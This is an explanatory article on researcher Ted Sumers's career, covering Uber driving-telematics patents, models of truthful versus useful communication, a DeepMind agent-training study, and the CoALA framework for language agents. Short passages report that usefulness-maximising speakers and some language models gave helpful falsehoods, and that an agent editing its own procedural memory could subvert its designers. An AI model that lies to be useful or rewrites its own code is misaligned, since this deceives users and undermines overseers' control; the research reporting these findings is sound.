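# Ted Sumers: his career and research at Uber, Princeton and Anthropic

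## Data science at Automatic Labs and Uber, 2013 to 2019

Theodore (Ted) Sumers is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude large language models. He works on the safety of such models, including how to monitor them for misuse. His first career was in data science, and he spent most of it using data from phone sensors to work out how people drive.

Sumers worked as a data scientist and engineering manager, at Automatic Labs from 2013 to 2014 and then at the ride-hailing company Uber until 2019. These dates come from an online professional profile. Uber named him in patent filings from 2016, 2017 and 2018, which is consistent with the profile but doesn't show when he joined or left. He then took a doctorate at Princeton under the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, studying how people and machines learn from language, and defended it in April 2024. During the doctorate he also interned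 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and worked on language agents, which use a language model to choose actions. He joined Anthropic in 2024.

Automatic Labs was a San Francisco start-up that sold a small adapter for the diagnostic port under a car's dashboard. The adapter sent readings from the car's electronics to the driver's phone. Little is public about what Sumers did there. At Uber he worked on a closely related problem with poorer instruments, because most drivers had no adapter and the company had to rely on their phones.

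### Measuring driving with a phone

The industry calls this kind of work telematics. The term now usually means tracking the details of a vehicle's movements for purposes such as driving safety, driver profiling and running a fleet more efficiently, according to *Using mobile sensor data to encourage safer driving*, an engineering post from the Southeast Asian ride-hailing company Grab.

Uber began using phone sensor data partly because of disputes over ratings. Passengers rate their drivers, and repeated low ratings can lead to a suspension, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Sensor Designed to Track Driver Behavior* (2016). But a complaint about speeding is one person's word against another's. In late 2015 Uber began an experiment in Texas to check such complaints against data from the driver's phone, Fortune reported in January 2016. In *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, a post on Uber's blog, chief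 security officer Joe Sullivan explained that if a rider complained of hard braking or fast acceleration, staff could look at the sensor record of that trip. If the record supported the complaint, they could contact the driver. If it didn't, they could keep the complaint from hurting the driver's rating.

A broader programme followed within months. Just before the Independence Day weekend, Uber (2016) announced four pilot features for drivers in 11 US cities and pointed technical readers to its engineering blog. Andrew Beinstein and Sumers, members of Uber's Driving Safety team, had published "How Uber Engineering Increases Safe Driving with Telematics" there. Drawing on the article at the time, Hines reported in *How Does Uber Track Drivers?* that the team judged itself by how much it could reduce crashes, complaints about driving, and trips on which it detected unsafe driving.

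The system read three sensors that nearly every smartphone already had. GPS gives the phone's position, and software can calculate speed from successive positions. The accelerometer measures acceleration, and the gyroscope measures rotation. These are enough to detect a hard stop. A car that brakes from 50 kilometres an hour to a standstill in three seconds decelerates at about 4.6 metres per second squared, nearly half the acceleration due to gravity. The accelerometer in a phone lying still in that car registers a large, sustained reading along the direction of travel. GPS also shows the stop, though more coarsely, as a drop in speed.

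*Summary Draft 1* (2017), a student's summary of the article, describes how the readings were then processed. Uber's trip software handled each journey's GPS record, while a separate component, the Vehicle Movement Processor, checked for signs such as harsh braking and sudden acceleration. Both sets of data went into Kafka, which carries large streams of messages between programs, and then into long-term storage on Hadoop, which spreads files over many machines. Large scheduled computations turned the stored trips into statistics, such as each city's daily average for hard brakes. The results were kept in a search index, and Uber's developers could retrieve them from their own software.

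Those city averages were presumably the basis for one of the four features, a daily report that compared a driver's habits with those of other drivers in the same city and suggested how to give a smoother ride. After a trip, drivers also got notes on how often they had braked or accelerated too hard, as Hines described. During the day's driving, the other three features reminded drivers to take a break at times when people are usually tired, advised them to put the phone in a mount instead of holding it, and displayed the car's speed.

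Uber's announcement included no evidence that any of this reduced crashes. Its statistics were about drunk driving, and the four features were pilots that drivers had not yet seen.

Some people in the industry doubted that the measurements were good enough. Chris Lambert, chief technology officer of Uber's rival Lyft, said his company had decided against the technology for the time being because of the risk of false reports. Addady (2016) gave the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a collision and gets penalized for it. The objection is serious because the sensors record how a car moved but not why. Uber replied that it was not using the programme to penalize or reward drivers "for now", in Claims Journal's phrase. That limited the harm a false report could do, but reducing the number of false reports was a statistical problem, which Sumers had already started working on.

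### The patents

Patent Leaderboard's *Theodore Russell Sumers*, a list compiled from US patent records, shows twelve granted patents that name him, all belonging to Uber. Five concern choosing pickup points and using augmented reality (graphics laid over a camera image) to help riders and drivers find each other. Two concern simplifying GPS data for building maps and calculating distances. He shares credit with colleagues on eleven of the patents, and the list doesn't show who contributed what.

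The exception is Uber's patent *Network computer system for analyzing driving actions of drivers on road segments*, with Sumers as the only inventor. Uber filed a provisional application in February 2016, about three weeks after the post about checking complaints, and the patent office granted the patent in May 2019. It is the best available evidence of how he thought about the problem, but weaker evidence of what Uber ran, since companies often patent things they never build.

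Sumers starts from the trouble with phones. An accelerometer gives a fine-grained picture of a car's motion, but only while the phone moves with the car. A driver who picks the phone up to look at a map produces readings that can pass for braking or steering. His method therefore runs several checks before it trusts a reading:

1. The system takes the measured acceleration and splits it by direction. Acceleration along the line of travel indicates braking or use of the accelerator pedal, and sideways acceleration indicates steering.
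2. It looks in the app's log for screen taps, button presses or other handling of the phone at the same moment. If it finds any, it marks the reading as unreliable.
3. It compares the reading with GPS. A car that has just braked hard should not turn up a second later where only a car at full speed could be. Where the car has a diagnostic adapter, of the general kind Automatic sold, its readings can confirm or refute the event too.
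4. It gives the event a grade, for instance from 1 to 10 for the severity of braking, together with a confidence value that reflects how well the sources agree.

The system then uses GPS to assign each event to a particular stretch of road, which is the patent's central idea. It pools the graded events from all drivers who pass over that stretch, gives less weight to the doubtful ones, and computes a baseline, such as how hard people typically brake at a given intersection. It can keep separate baselines for rain, rush hour or roadworks. It rates a driver's braking as harsh or gentle by comparing it with how other drivers brake in the same place and conditions.

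This partly answers the Lyft objection. If everyone brakes hard at an intersection because of a badly placed stop sign, a fixed threshold would count against every driver, whereas the baseline would suggest that the intersection is the problem. Sumers suggests that cities could use the data to find hazardous roads. But a driver who swerves around a child would still look like an outlier, and averaging over other drivers can't show why that driver swerved.

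He also lists uses that go beyond Uber's public assurances in 2016. The system could rate individual drivers against the baseline and attach the results to their accounts. It could measure how often drivers handle their phones while driving and trace each distraction to the app or feature that caused it. A software company could then release an update to some drivers first and check whether they became more distracted than the rest.

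The first claim of the granted patent is narrower than the patent's description. It covers a method for catching fraud, whereas a published application of the same title opens by claiming a method for analysing the driving behaviour of a population. Some drivers invented trips by sending false GPS data to collect payment without driving. Faking a trip is hard because the data has to match the physical road. The supposed car may climb a steep hill at a speed no other car manages there, or the phone's barometer may show no change in air pressure on a road that gains height. If the new data differs from the baseline by more than a set threshold, which the claim does not quantify, the system classifies the trip as false and identifies the driver.

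Sumers and six colleagues, including Beinstein, used the same sensors to monitor the car itself. Uber's drivers supply their own vehicles, which nobody inspects day to day. *Vehicle monitoring system* (De, Tyagi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which the phone records sound and vibration at informative moments, such as when the car is idling or turning. The system compares the recording with values expected for that make and model. An unusual vibration at idle may mean that the engine needs attention, and the system prompts the driver to have the car serviced. A poor rating from a passenger can trigger the check, in which case the system uses sensor readings to test a person's complaint, as in the Texas experiment. The system could also verify that the driver is using the car registered with Uber.

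Both of these methods depend on engineers deciding beforehand what to measure. By the end of 2018 Sumers was a co-inventor on a patent application (not one of the twelve granted patents) that left more of that decision to machine learning. *Event Detection Using Sensor Data* (Volk, Karaletsos and colleagues, 2019) addresses a shortage of labels. Training a model in the ordinary way to recognize, say, a crash requires many recordings marked "crash" or "no crash". Uber had enormous quantities of noisy sensor data from many different models of phone, but almost none of it was labeled.

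The company did know some rough facts about every trip, however. It knew to within a few seconds when a trip began and ended, and it knew that between those moments the driver's phone and the rider's phone should be in the same car. Volk and colleagues use such facts as what they call weak labels. They take three snippets of sensor data, A, B and C, where A and B ought to be similar (two phones in one car, for example) and C ought to differ. A neural network turns each snippet into a short list of numbers, x(A), x(B) and x(C), which one can picture as points in space. Training adjusts the network until

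distance between x(A) and x(B) < distance between x(A) and x(C)

holds for as many triplets as possible. Nobody has to say what the snippets contain, only which two are more alike.

A network trained on this alone might discard everything that did not help with the comparison. The inventors therefore also require that another network be able to reconstruct the original snippet from x(A), so x(A) has to retain most of the snippet's information. They give the system known facts, such as the phone model, separately so that two phones do not seem alike merely because the same company made them. Once trained, the system converts new sensor data into points and compares them with those it has learned. This might let it detect, among other things, dangerous driving, accidents, fraud, and whether the rider and driver are really travelling together.

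### The field he moved into

Sumers does not appear to have said publicly why he left Uber for a doctorate. His work at Uber and his later research both involve inferring something hidden from indirect evidence, but so does much of data science, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his reasons.

The field he entered, computational cognitive science, studies the mind by building mathematical models of the problems it solves and testing those models against how people behave. Griffiths's laboratory at Princeton works mainly on how people reach good conclusions from little data and with limited time to think. In an experiment published in 2006, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as a film's final earnings from its earnings so far. The best possible guess depends on how film earnings are distributed in general, with most films earning modest sums and a few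 earning enormous ones. Probability theory gives a formula for combining that background knowledge with the film's earnings so far. People's guesses were close to the formula's answers, and they changed in the right way when the question was about human lifespans, which follow a different distribution.

Sumers's own research also draws on reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. In the standard set-up an agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, is in some situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. Learning consists of changing the agent's choices so as to raise the total reward it can expect over time, usually written

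r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A reward function scores how good each outcome is for an agent or a person. Writing one is harder than it looks. Suppose a designer wants a program to drive safely and uses the number of hard brakes as a proxy for safety. The reward function gives points for a quick trip and subtracts points for each hard brake. The program may then learn to brake late or not at all, even when someone steps into the road.

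People usually communicate by talking rather than by giving each other reward functions, and much of what they convey is not in the words. A passenger who tells the driver "I'm in no hurry" has literally said something about a schedule, but most drivers will understand it as a request to slow down. The driver has to consider why the passenger mentioned the schedule, and the likeliest reason is that the car is going too fast. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from the literal meaning to the intended one. In *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey of computational work on the subject, Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022) stress how heavily people rely on context to do this, which lets them be brief and still be understood.

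## The Princeton doctorate and learning from language, 2019 to 2024

Sumers did his doctorate in Griffiths's laboratory on an NDSEG fellowship, which the US Department of Defense awards to doctoral students in science and engineering.

Princeton University (2021) announced his general exam, which doctoral students take partway through the degree, for 12 April 2021. Griffiths was on the committee with Karthik Narasimhan, a computer scientist who works on language, and the linguist Adele Goldberg. He defended his dissertation, "Grounding Communication in Real-World Action", on 24 April 2024. Princeton University (2024) listed Griffiths, Goldberg and the machine-learning researcher Ryan Adams as examiners, and Griffiths, Narasimhan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT as readers. The degree was almost certainly in computer science, since that department announced both events and his papers list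 it as his affiliation, though one online profile gives the subject as cognitive science.

The exam's title, "Communication as Optimal Control", sums up the idea behind most of the work. In engineering, optimal control means choosing inputs that steer a system, such as an aircraft, towards a desired state. In Sumers's version, the inputs are a speaker's words and the system is the listener's beliefs. The speaker cares about those beliefs because they determine what the listener will do.

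### Showing and telling

People can also teach by demonstrating, so Sumers first compared demonstration with language. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) paired people online for a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner saw only coloured shapes and had to discover which were valuable. In one version pink circles were worth the most, circles of other colours were worth less, triangles were worth nothing and squares lost points.

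The other player, the teacher, knew what every object was worth. After each of the ten rounds, some teachers sent chat messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. The researchers also varied whether teachers saw only the point values or the learner's shapes and colours as well.

Learners did about equally well with both methods when the teacher could see the shapes and colours, averaging 100 points with chat and 98 with demonstration. When the teacher couldn't see them, learners averaged 59 with chat and 105 with demonstration. People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so chat had become nearly worthless. The reason is fairly clear from the messages. Teachers who could see the shapes and colours mentioned them, for example by talking about pink circles, while the others wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round because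 the objects had moved. Demonstrators mostly just played as well as they could, which didn't depend on what the learner saw.

Demonstration had a different weakness, in that it didn't show whether a teacher wanted a pink circle for its colour, its shape, or the combination of the two. The researchers used the last three rounds to estimate how much learners valued each feature. Only learners whose teachers could both chat and see the shapes and colours gave the combination of pink and circle its proper weight.

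This experiment doesn't show that language is the better way to teach, but Sumers reports in his dissertation's abstract that language was superior for conveying abstract rules. That claim probably rests on later experiments with Robert Hawkins, then also at Princeton, which the group published in *Cognition* in 2023 as "Show or tell? Exploring when (and why) teaching with language outperforms demonstration". *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), by other researchers, describes a similar result in simulations, where artificial agents taught one another better by demonstration when the task was easy and by language as it got harder.

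Sumers also worked with Bill Thompson, Bas van Opheusden and Griffiths on a 2022 study in *Science*. The study found that complex sorting methods survived across generations of participants when people could choose whom to learn from, and often died out when they couldn't.

### What an utterance is worth

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that speakers follow maxims, including to be truthful and to be relevant. These maxims can conflict. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) cites an example from earlier research, in which people asked the time often round it to the nearest five minutes but give the exact time to someone setting a watch.

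Mathematical models of communication had usually scored an utterance by how much it improves the listener's beliefs. Taken alone, that standard has an odd consequence. If a friend is about to step into a busy street, it can be just as informative to mention a passing cloud as an oncoming car. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, scored utterances by their effect on the listener's choices instead. Mark Ho, another Princeton researcher, was a co-author. Their formula is

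U(u | A, w) = Σ π(a | u, A) × R(a, w), summed over every option a in A

Here u is what the speaker says, A is the listener's set of options, and w is the true state of the world. R(a, w) is the true reward of option a, and π(a | u, A) is the probability that the listener chooses it after hearing u. The listener estimates each option's reward from what the speaker said and chooses a with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward). A larger β makes the listener more likely to choose the option with the highest estimated reward. The utility is therefore the expected true reward of the listener's choice, even if the listener's beliefs are false.

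Suppose the listener is picking one of three mushrooms: plain green, spotted red or plain blue. Green is worth 2, spots are worth 1, blue is worth −2, and red and plain are worth nothing. The listener doesn't know these values and at first expects 0 from each mushroom. The true statement "Spots are worth 1" leads the listener to pick the spotted red mushroom, which earns 1. If the listener instead hears "Green is worth 1", which is false, they pick the green mushroom and earn 2. If the listener sometimes errs, with β set at 3 as in the 2021 simulations, the two statements have utilities of 0.91 and 1.77.

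In this case the speaker could avoid the conflict by saying "green is worth 2", which is true and slightly more useful than either. That isn't always possible. When the best mushroom available is spotted, "spots are worth 2" is false, but it makes the listener more likely to take that mushroom than the truth would.

In the simulations, a speaker who maximized this utility told the truth only 36% of the time. Listeners earned an average reward of 1.28, compared with 0.54 when the speaker picked true statements at random. But they had learned falsehoods, and they earned only 0.52 when they used them with other sets of objects. When the speaker considered all nine possible objects instead of the three in front of the listener, 53% of statements were true and the listener's average reward across different sets rose to 0.95. A speaker who always chose the most useful statement was truthful every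 time and earned the listener 1.28. Telling the truth may therefore be valuable partly because listeners reuse what they hear.

The 2021 paper had no human participants. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, supplied them in two experiments, and found that people care about truth for its own sake as well as about usefulness. When the two conflicted, participants traded one against the other by degrees and did not put either first. The model gives each statement the score

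λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truth

where usefulness is the utility above and truth is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A speaker with λ = 0 cares only about truth, and a speaker with λ = 1 only about usefulness. Someone who had to choose between the first two mushroom statements above would prefer the false one once λ passed about 0.7.

Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, documentation for a code library on Hawkins's website, gives the values of λ that best fitted the participants. The value was 0.55 when people could choose among 30 statements and 0.75 when they judged whether to endorse particular ones. It was 0.15 in a version of the second task that biased people towards truth, and 0.90 in a version that biased them towards relevance. Because the values vary so much, λ seems to describe how people behave under particular instructions more than a fixed trait.

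Liu and Sumers, who co-led the 2024 paper, gave the same game to language models. They compared two of the models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and found that it made both models more truthful and more helpful. Asking models to reason step by step before answering generally made them more helpful, but most of them also made more false statements, and a much larger share of their false statements helped the listener. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were truthful throughout the first experiment, so the game didn't require the other models to trade truthfulness for helpfulness.

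### Instructions and descriptions

The mushroom speakers so far could only describe features. People also give orders, and most earlier research on giving language to AI systems had concentrated on those. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, a paper at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Hadfield-Menell joined Sumers, Hawkins, Ho and Griffiths to put both into one model. They asked when a helpful speaker should give an order, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", and when the speaker should describe a feature, such as "blue is worth −2".

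The answer depends on how many choices the listener will make after hearing the advice. The researchers call this number the horizon, H, and score an utterance as

U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future)

U(present) is the reward from the choice that the speaker can see, and U(future) is the average reward over choices that the speaker can't foresee. If the listener will pick one mushroom and go home, H is 1 and only U(present) counts. If the listener will visit four patches, U(future) gets three quarters of the weight.

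An instruction is hard to beat in the current patch because it can always name the best mushroom there. But that mushroom may be missing from the next patch, where a listener who takes instructions literally would then have to pick at random. A description of blue is useful wherever there are blue mushrooms. In simulations, speakers who could use either kind of utterance shifted toward descriptions as the horizon grew. With a long enough horizon, they described green even when the first patch had nothing green in it, because that was the most useful information for other patches. They used instructions more when each patch held more mushrooms, because describing one feature then often fails to pick out the best one.

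The listener has the reverse problem. If the guide was thinking only of this patch, "take the spotted red mushroom" means that it is better than its two neighbours and not much else. If the guide had later patches in mind, it suggests that spots or redness are valuable in general. A listener who assumes the wrong horizon will learn too much or too little from the remark. So the researchers built one that infers the horizon and the feature values together:

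P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w), summed over possible horizons H

The listener weights each combination of horizon and feature values by how likely a speaker would be to say u in patch s if that combination were true. The form of the advice is a clue to the speaker's horizon, because speakers with short horizons tend to give instructions.

To test this, 99 people each advised 28 fictional tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches. The guides could see only the first patch, and chose their advice from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest, as the model predicts. The researchers then gave all 2,772 pieces of advice to several artificial listeners and measured how well each would choose in future patches. They also had each listener make 25 further choices while learning from its own experience as well as the advice,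 and measured how much reward it lost compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

| Listener | Average future reward | Reward lost over 25 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes advice literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Told the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

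Inferring the horizon worked about as well as knowing it, and better than assuming one. It even led to slightly higher future reward than knowing the horizon, apparently because people didn't follow the theory exactly and the listener with the true horizon relied too heavily on the theory.

Nearly all the benefit came from instructions. On descriptions, the listener that inferred the horizon did slightly worse than the literal one. It allowed that a guide who said "spots are worth 1" might be distorting the truth to be useful, but the real guides almost always told the truth. Sumers and colleagues proposed adding a preference for truth to the model of the speaker, and the experiments published in 2023 support this change.

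### Feedback in ordinary words

Choosing from a menu is a long way from talking. Sumers had already tried unrestricted language in a paper written before his general exam. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, reused the game of the robot and the coloured shapes, with teachers who could see everything and type whatever they liked. They began by recording 104 pairs of people and sorted what the teachers wrote into three kinds of feedback:

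- Evaluative feedback praises or criticizes what the learner just did, as in "Good job". It appeared in 63% of rounds.
- Descriptive feedback is about the features themselves, as in "I think Yellow is bad". It appeared in 34%.
- Imperative feedback says what the learner should have done, as in "Top left would have been better". It appeared in only 6%, probably because listing the right objects takes longer than describing them.

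Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers' method treats all three as evidence about the same hidden quantities, the values that the teacher attaches to each feature. The program first measures how positive or negative a message is, using existing software for analysing sentiment in social media posts. It then works out which features the message is about. For "Good job" these are the features of the objects that the learner just collected, for "top left" those of the objects in that corner, and for "yellow" just yellow. Finally it fits the equation

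sentiment ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where each f records how far the message concerns a feature and each w is the value the teacher gives it. If a learner collects pink circles and hears "Good job", the estimates for pink and for circles both rise. Later messages help to separate them.

The researchers built two versions. The "literal" one applies only the equation, while the "pragmatic" one adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher just writes "pink circles", it takes this as approval. It also assumes that teachers mention what matters, so it gradually lowers its estimates for features that nobody mentions. A third program, a small neural network with no such rules, learned to predict the teacher's values directly from the words and the learner's actions. It trained on 388 rounds from the human pairs, from which the researchers made more examples by swapping the colours and shapes.

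They then recruited 148 new people to teach the three programs live. Averaged over ten rounds, the literal program scored 34.7% of the maximum, the network 35.0% and the pragmatic program 42.8%. Human learners, who unlike the programs saw their score after each round, had scored 44.3%. The pragmatic program's two simple assumptions about conversation therefore closed most of the gap between the literal program and human learners. The network did better when it learned from the messages of many teachers instead of one, which suggests that individual habits of speech hurt its performance. It also mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

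### The limits of small games

In all of these games an object's value depends on a few visible features, and in the mushroom games it is their sum. Many real preferences don't work like that, since a person may like salt in soup and hate it in coffee. In the mushroom games, the listener's choice in one patch also has no effect on the next. Sumers and colleagues chose this arrangement to separate learning what is valuable from planning how to get it. They accept that longer tasks would need a model of planning, and that real conversations go back and forth instead of ending after one remark.

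The mushroom models also assume that speaker and listener already agree on what every word means. They couldn't interpret a remark like "I'm in no hurry" from a passenger, because it doesn't name an action or give a feature's value. The 2020 programs could handle people's own wording, but two of them relied on lists of words for a few colours and shapes, and the third had trained on the same game. Sumers and colleagues suggested using language models trained on much more text, and also using tasks in which people teach how the world works as well as what they want.

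The speakers in these studies had no reason to mislead anyone for their own benefit, and in the robot games the teacher and learner earned a bonus from the same score. Advisers outside the laboratory often have their own interests. Sumers addressed this at the end of his doctorate with Kerem Oktar and Griffiths, in a 2024 conference paper, "A rational model of vigilance in motivated communication".

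## The DeepMind internship and work on language agents, 2022 to 2024

From 2022 Sumers worked with the larger, pretrained models that he and his co-authors had suggested using after the robot games. Pretrained models are trained on huge amounts of text or images before anyone adapts them to a particular task. The change first appears in ML Anthology's list of his machine-learning publications, *Sumers, Theodore*, with a 2022 workshop paper on using language models to predict which things people judge to be similar. By 2024 most of his listed papers involved pretrained models.

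Sumers did this work alongside his dissertation. The abstract in Princeton University's *Ted Sumers FPO* (2024), the notice of his thesis defence, does not cover his internship project or his framework for language agents, and it mentions large language models only in discussing implications.

### Teaching an agent with another model's descriptions

*Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) states on its first page that Sumers did the work while interning at DeepMind. It gives no dates for the internship, but it was posted in January 2023, so he probably did most of the work in 2022. His co-authors, Kenneth Marino, Arun Ahuja, Rob Fergus and Ishita Dasgupta, worked at DeepMind in New York.

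The team wanted to teach words to an embodied agent, in this case a program that controls a simulated body. The agent has to connect "banana" with what it sees and with the movements it can make. Researchers usually train such agents on recordings of behaviour that people have labelled with descriptions, which are expensive and hard to reuse for a different agent. Uber had faced a similar shortage of labels. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text, has already learned from the internet what a banana looks like, so the team used one to teach the agent. They chose DeepMind's Flamingo, which has 80 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the agent had 57 million.

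Their method adapts hindsight experience replay, a technique from 2017. Suppose an agent has instructions to lift a plane and lifts a banana instead. It has failed, but the recording is a perfect example of how to "lift a banana". Write f(g, s) = 1 if situation s satisfies goal g, and 0 if it doesn't. The technique needs a function m that looks at the final situation and returns a goal that the agent did achieve:

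f(m(s), s) = 1 for every s

Flamingo takes the place of m, although it sees only a picture of the situation and can be wrong about it. The experiments took place in Playhouse, a simulated three-dimensional house full of everyday objects:

1. The researchers trained an agent to imitate recordings of people, leaving out every episode that mentioned the words they planned to teach. This agent could lift things but didn't know what a plane was.
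2. They told it to "lift an object" about 10,000 times and kept the final picture from each attempt.
3. They showed Flamingo each picture and asked, "What is this object?"
4. They put "Lift a" in front of Flamingo's answer and retrained the agent as if that had been the instruction all along.

They then asked the agent for particular objects and counted how often it lifted the right one. For comparison, they tested the agent before retraining and, in the experiments on names and colours, a version retrained on correct labels from the simulator.

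| What the agent had to learn | Before retraining | Flamingo's labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of ten objects | 7.1% | 64.4% | 97.9% |
| Names of five objects in varying colours | 19.6% | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Colours of the same five objects | 18.4% | 80.6% | 99.5% |
| Food or toy, no example pictures | 46.0% | 60.8% | – |
| Food or toy, with example pictures | 46.0% | 84.7% | – |
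| What a person likes, following food and toys | about 50% | 76.7% | – |
| What a person likes, arbitrary list | about 50% | 64.2% | – |

For the colour test, the researchers reused the recordings from the test on five names and changed only the question, to "What color is this object?" Telling food from toys was harder because the simulated fruit looked like plastic, and Flamingo called most of it toys. With three example pictures each of two foods and two toys, success rose to 82.8%, and Flamingo also applied the categories to the six objects it had no examples of.

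The tests involving a person's preferences are most similar to Sumers's earlier work on learning what people want. But the researchers gave Flamingo the preferences, so it didn't have to infer them from what anyone said.

The most useful finding is that the kind of labeling error can matter more than the number of errors. When the researchers gave Flamingo 32 example pictures in the first test, the share of labels containing the right name rose from 54.7% to 77.2%, but the agent's success rate fell from 64.4% to 52.9%. Without examples, Flamingo's mistakes were mostly irrelevant labels such as "a cube", which did little harm because nobody later asked the agent for a cube. With examples, Flamingo gave one of the ten names even when its confidence was low, so the agent learned from pictures of carrots labeled "racket". Discarding the least confident half of the labels raised the success rate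 to 78.6%.

The agent had already learned from recordings of people how to lift objects, and Sumers and colleagues taught it which ones to lift. Their task suited the method unusually well because one final picture showed what the agent had done. Tasks with several steps would require the model to describe pairs of pictures or whole videos, which they suggest doing.

### Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents

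By 2023 many groups were building language agents, often with added memory and tools. Each group used its own terms, which made the agents hard to compare. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which Sumers wrote with Shunyu Yao, Griffiths and Narasimhan, proposed a common way to describe them, called CoALA. Yao, another Princeton doctoral student, had led the work on ReAct and Tree of Thoughts, two of the agents the paper discusses. Sumers and Yao contributed equally and tossed a coin to decide whose name went first. The final version appeared in 2024 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which gave it a Featured Certification.

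The framework starts from an old idea in computing, the production system. This is a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. In an example from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, a thermostat has a rule to turn on the furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. The earliest production systems worked on strings of text, with rules such as

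XYZ → XWZ

which replaces Y with W when Y stands between X and Z. A language model also changes a string. It takes a prompt X and adds a continuation Y, so its rule is X → XY, and it picks Y from many candidates with probability P(Y | X). Sumers and colleagues therefore describe a language model as a probabilistic production system.

AI researchers built cognitive architectures to choose between rules when several apply at once. These systems surrounded the rules with senses, memory and a procedure for making decisions. One of the best known, Soar, dates from the 1980s. It checks its rules against the contents of its working memory, uses the ones that match to propose and rank actions, and carries out the best action. Cognitive architectures lost popularity partly because people had to write many rules by hand and describe the world in formal logic. Language models avoid both problems, but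 they keep no information from one call to the next. CoALA replaces the rules with a language model and keeps the senses, memory and decision procedure.

The analogy is loose enough to fit almost any program that turns text into other text, so it doesn't establish that controls designed for Soar will suit a language model.

CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its actions and its decision procedure. The authors illustrate the four kinds of memory with an imaginary shopping assistant:

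- Working memory holds what the agent needs at the moment, such as the state of the conversation.
- Episodic memory holds past experience, such as a customer's earlier purchases.
- Semantic memory holds facts, such as which items are for sale.
- Procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do things. It includes both the agent's code and the language model itself.

External actions affect the outside world, for example by moving a robot, talking to someone or using a website. Internal actions work on memory. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory to working memory, reasoning uses the language model to produce new information from the contents of working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. A designer decides which memories an agent may change. The shopping assistant can record a purchase, but it can't edit the inventory or its own code. Sumers and colleagues consider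 it especially risky to let an agent change its procedural memory, because doing so can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions.

The agent acts in a repeating cycle. It uses retrieval and reasoning to propose one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, and selects one. It then carries out that action and observes the result.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, uses all of these kinds of action. If it has no goal, it reasons about its situation and proposes one, such as fighting a zombie. It retrieves relevant programs from its skill library and writes a new program for the fight. The new program may call an existing one to make a stone sword. Running the new program is the external action. In the next cycle, Voyager reads the game's feedback and judges whether it has succeeded. If so, it takes the learning action of saving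 the program in its library, which is part of its procedural memory. If not, it revises the program and tries again.

Voyager considers only one program at a time. Tree of Thoughts proposes several steps, rates them and can backtrack from a bad one, but it has no long-term memory to write to. None of the five agents that CoALA compares in detail can both weigh several options and write to long-term memory, a gap that the framework makes easy to see. CoALA also suggests that agents should judge how much deliberation a problem deserves. Sumers pursued that idea with C. Nicolò De Sabbata and Griffiths in a 2024 workshop paper, "Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models".

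### Uses and criticisms of CoALA

The main objection to CoALA is that it makes few predictions that could turn out to be false. It reports no experiments, and its categories are broad enough to fit almost any agent. CoALA counts Wikipedia as part of the environment because other people can edit it, and a private copy that only the agent can change as memory, but it lets designers draw the line elsewhere if they do so consistently. It even considers a future model that does all its remembering and planning inside its own neural network, and suggests that the framework could still guide researchers who look for those processes there.

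Sumers and colleagues defend CoALA as a shared vocabulary. They compare it with the Markov decision process, the standard formal description of reinforcement learning. That process makes no predictions about particular agents either, but it let researchers compare results and share software. By this standard, CoALA succeeds if other people find its terms useful, and some clearly do. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) says it has become the standard reference for thinking about agent memory, and *MAPLE* (2026), a design for agents that adapt to individual users, calls its four kinds of memory a valuable classification.

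*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of CoALA's categories. Gao and colleagues started with those categories and revised them against 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 papers. Reasoning was the most common kind of action in the resulting scheme, and planning was also well represented. Learning had weaker support. Researchers often used the word interchangeably with "reflecting", and Gao and colleagues kept it as a separate category largely for theoretical reasons. It was also the rarest action in 300 records of three agents at work. Because the scheme began with CoALA's categories, the fact that the others survived supports CoALA only modestly.

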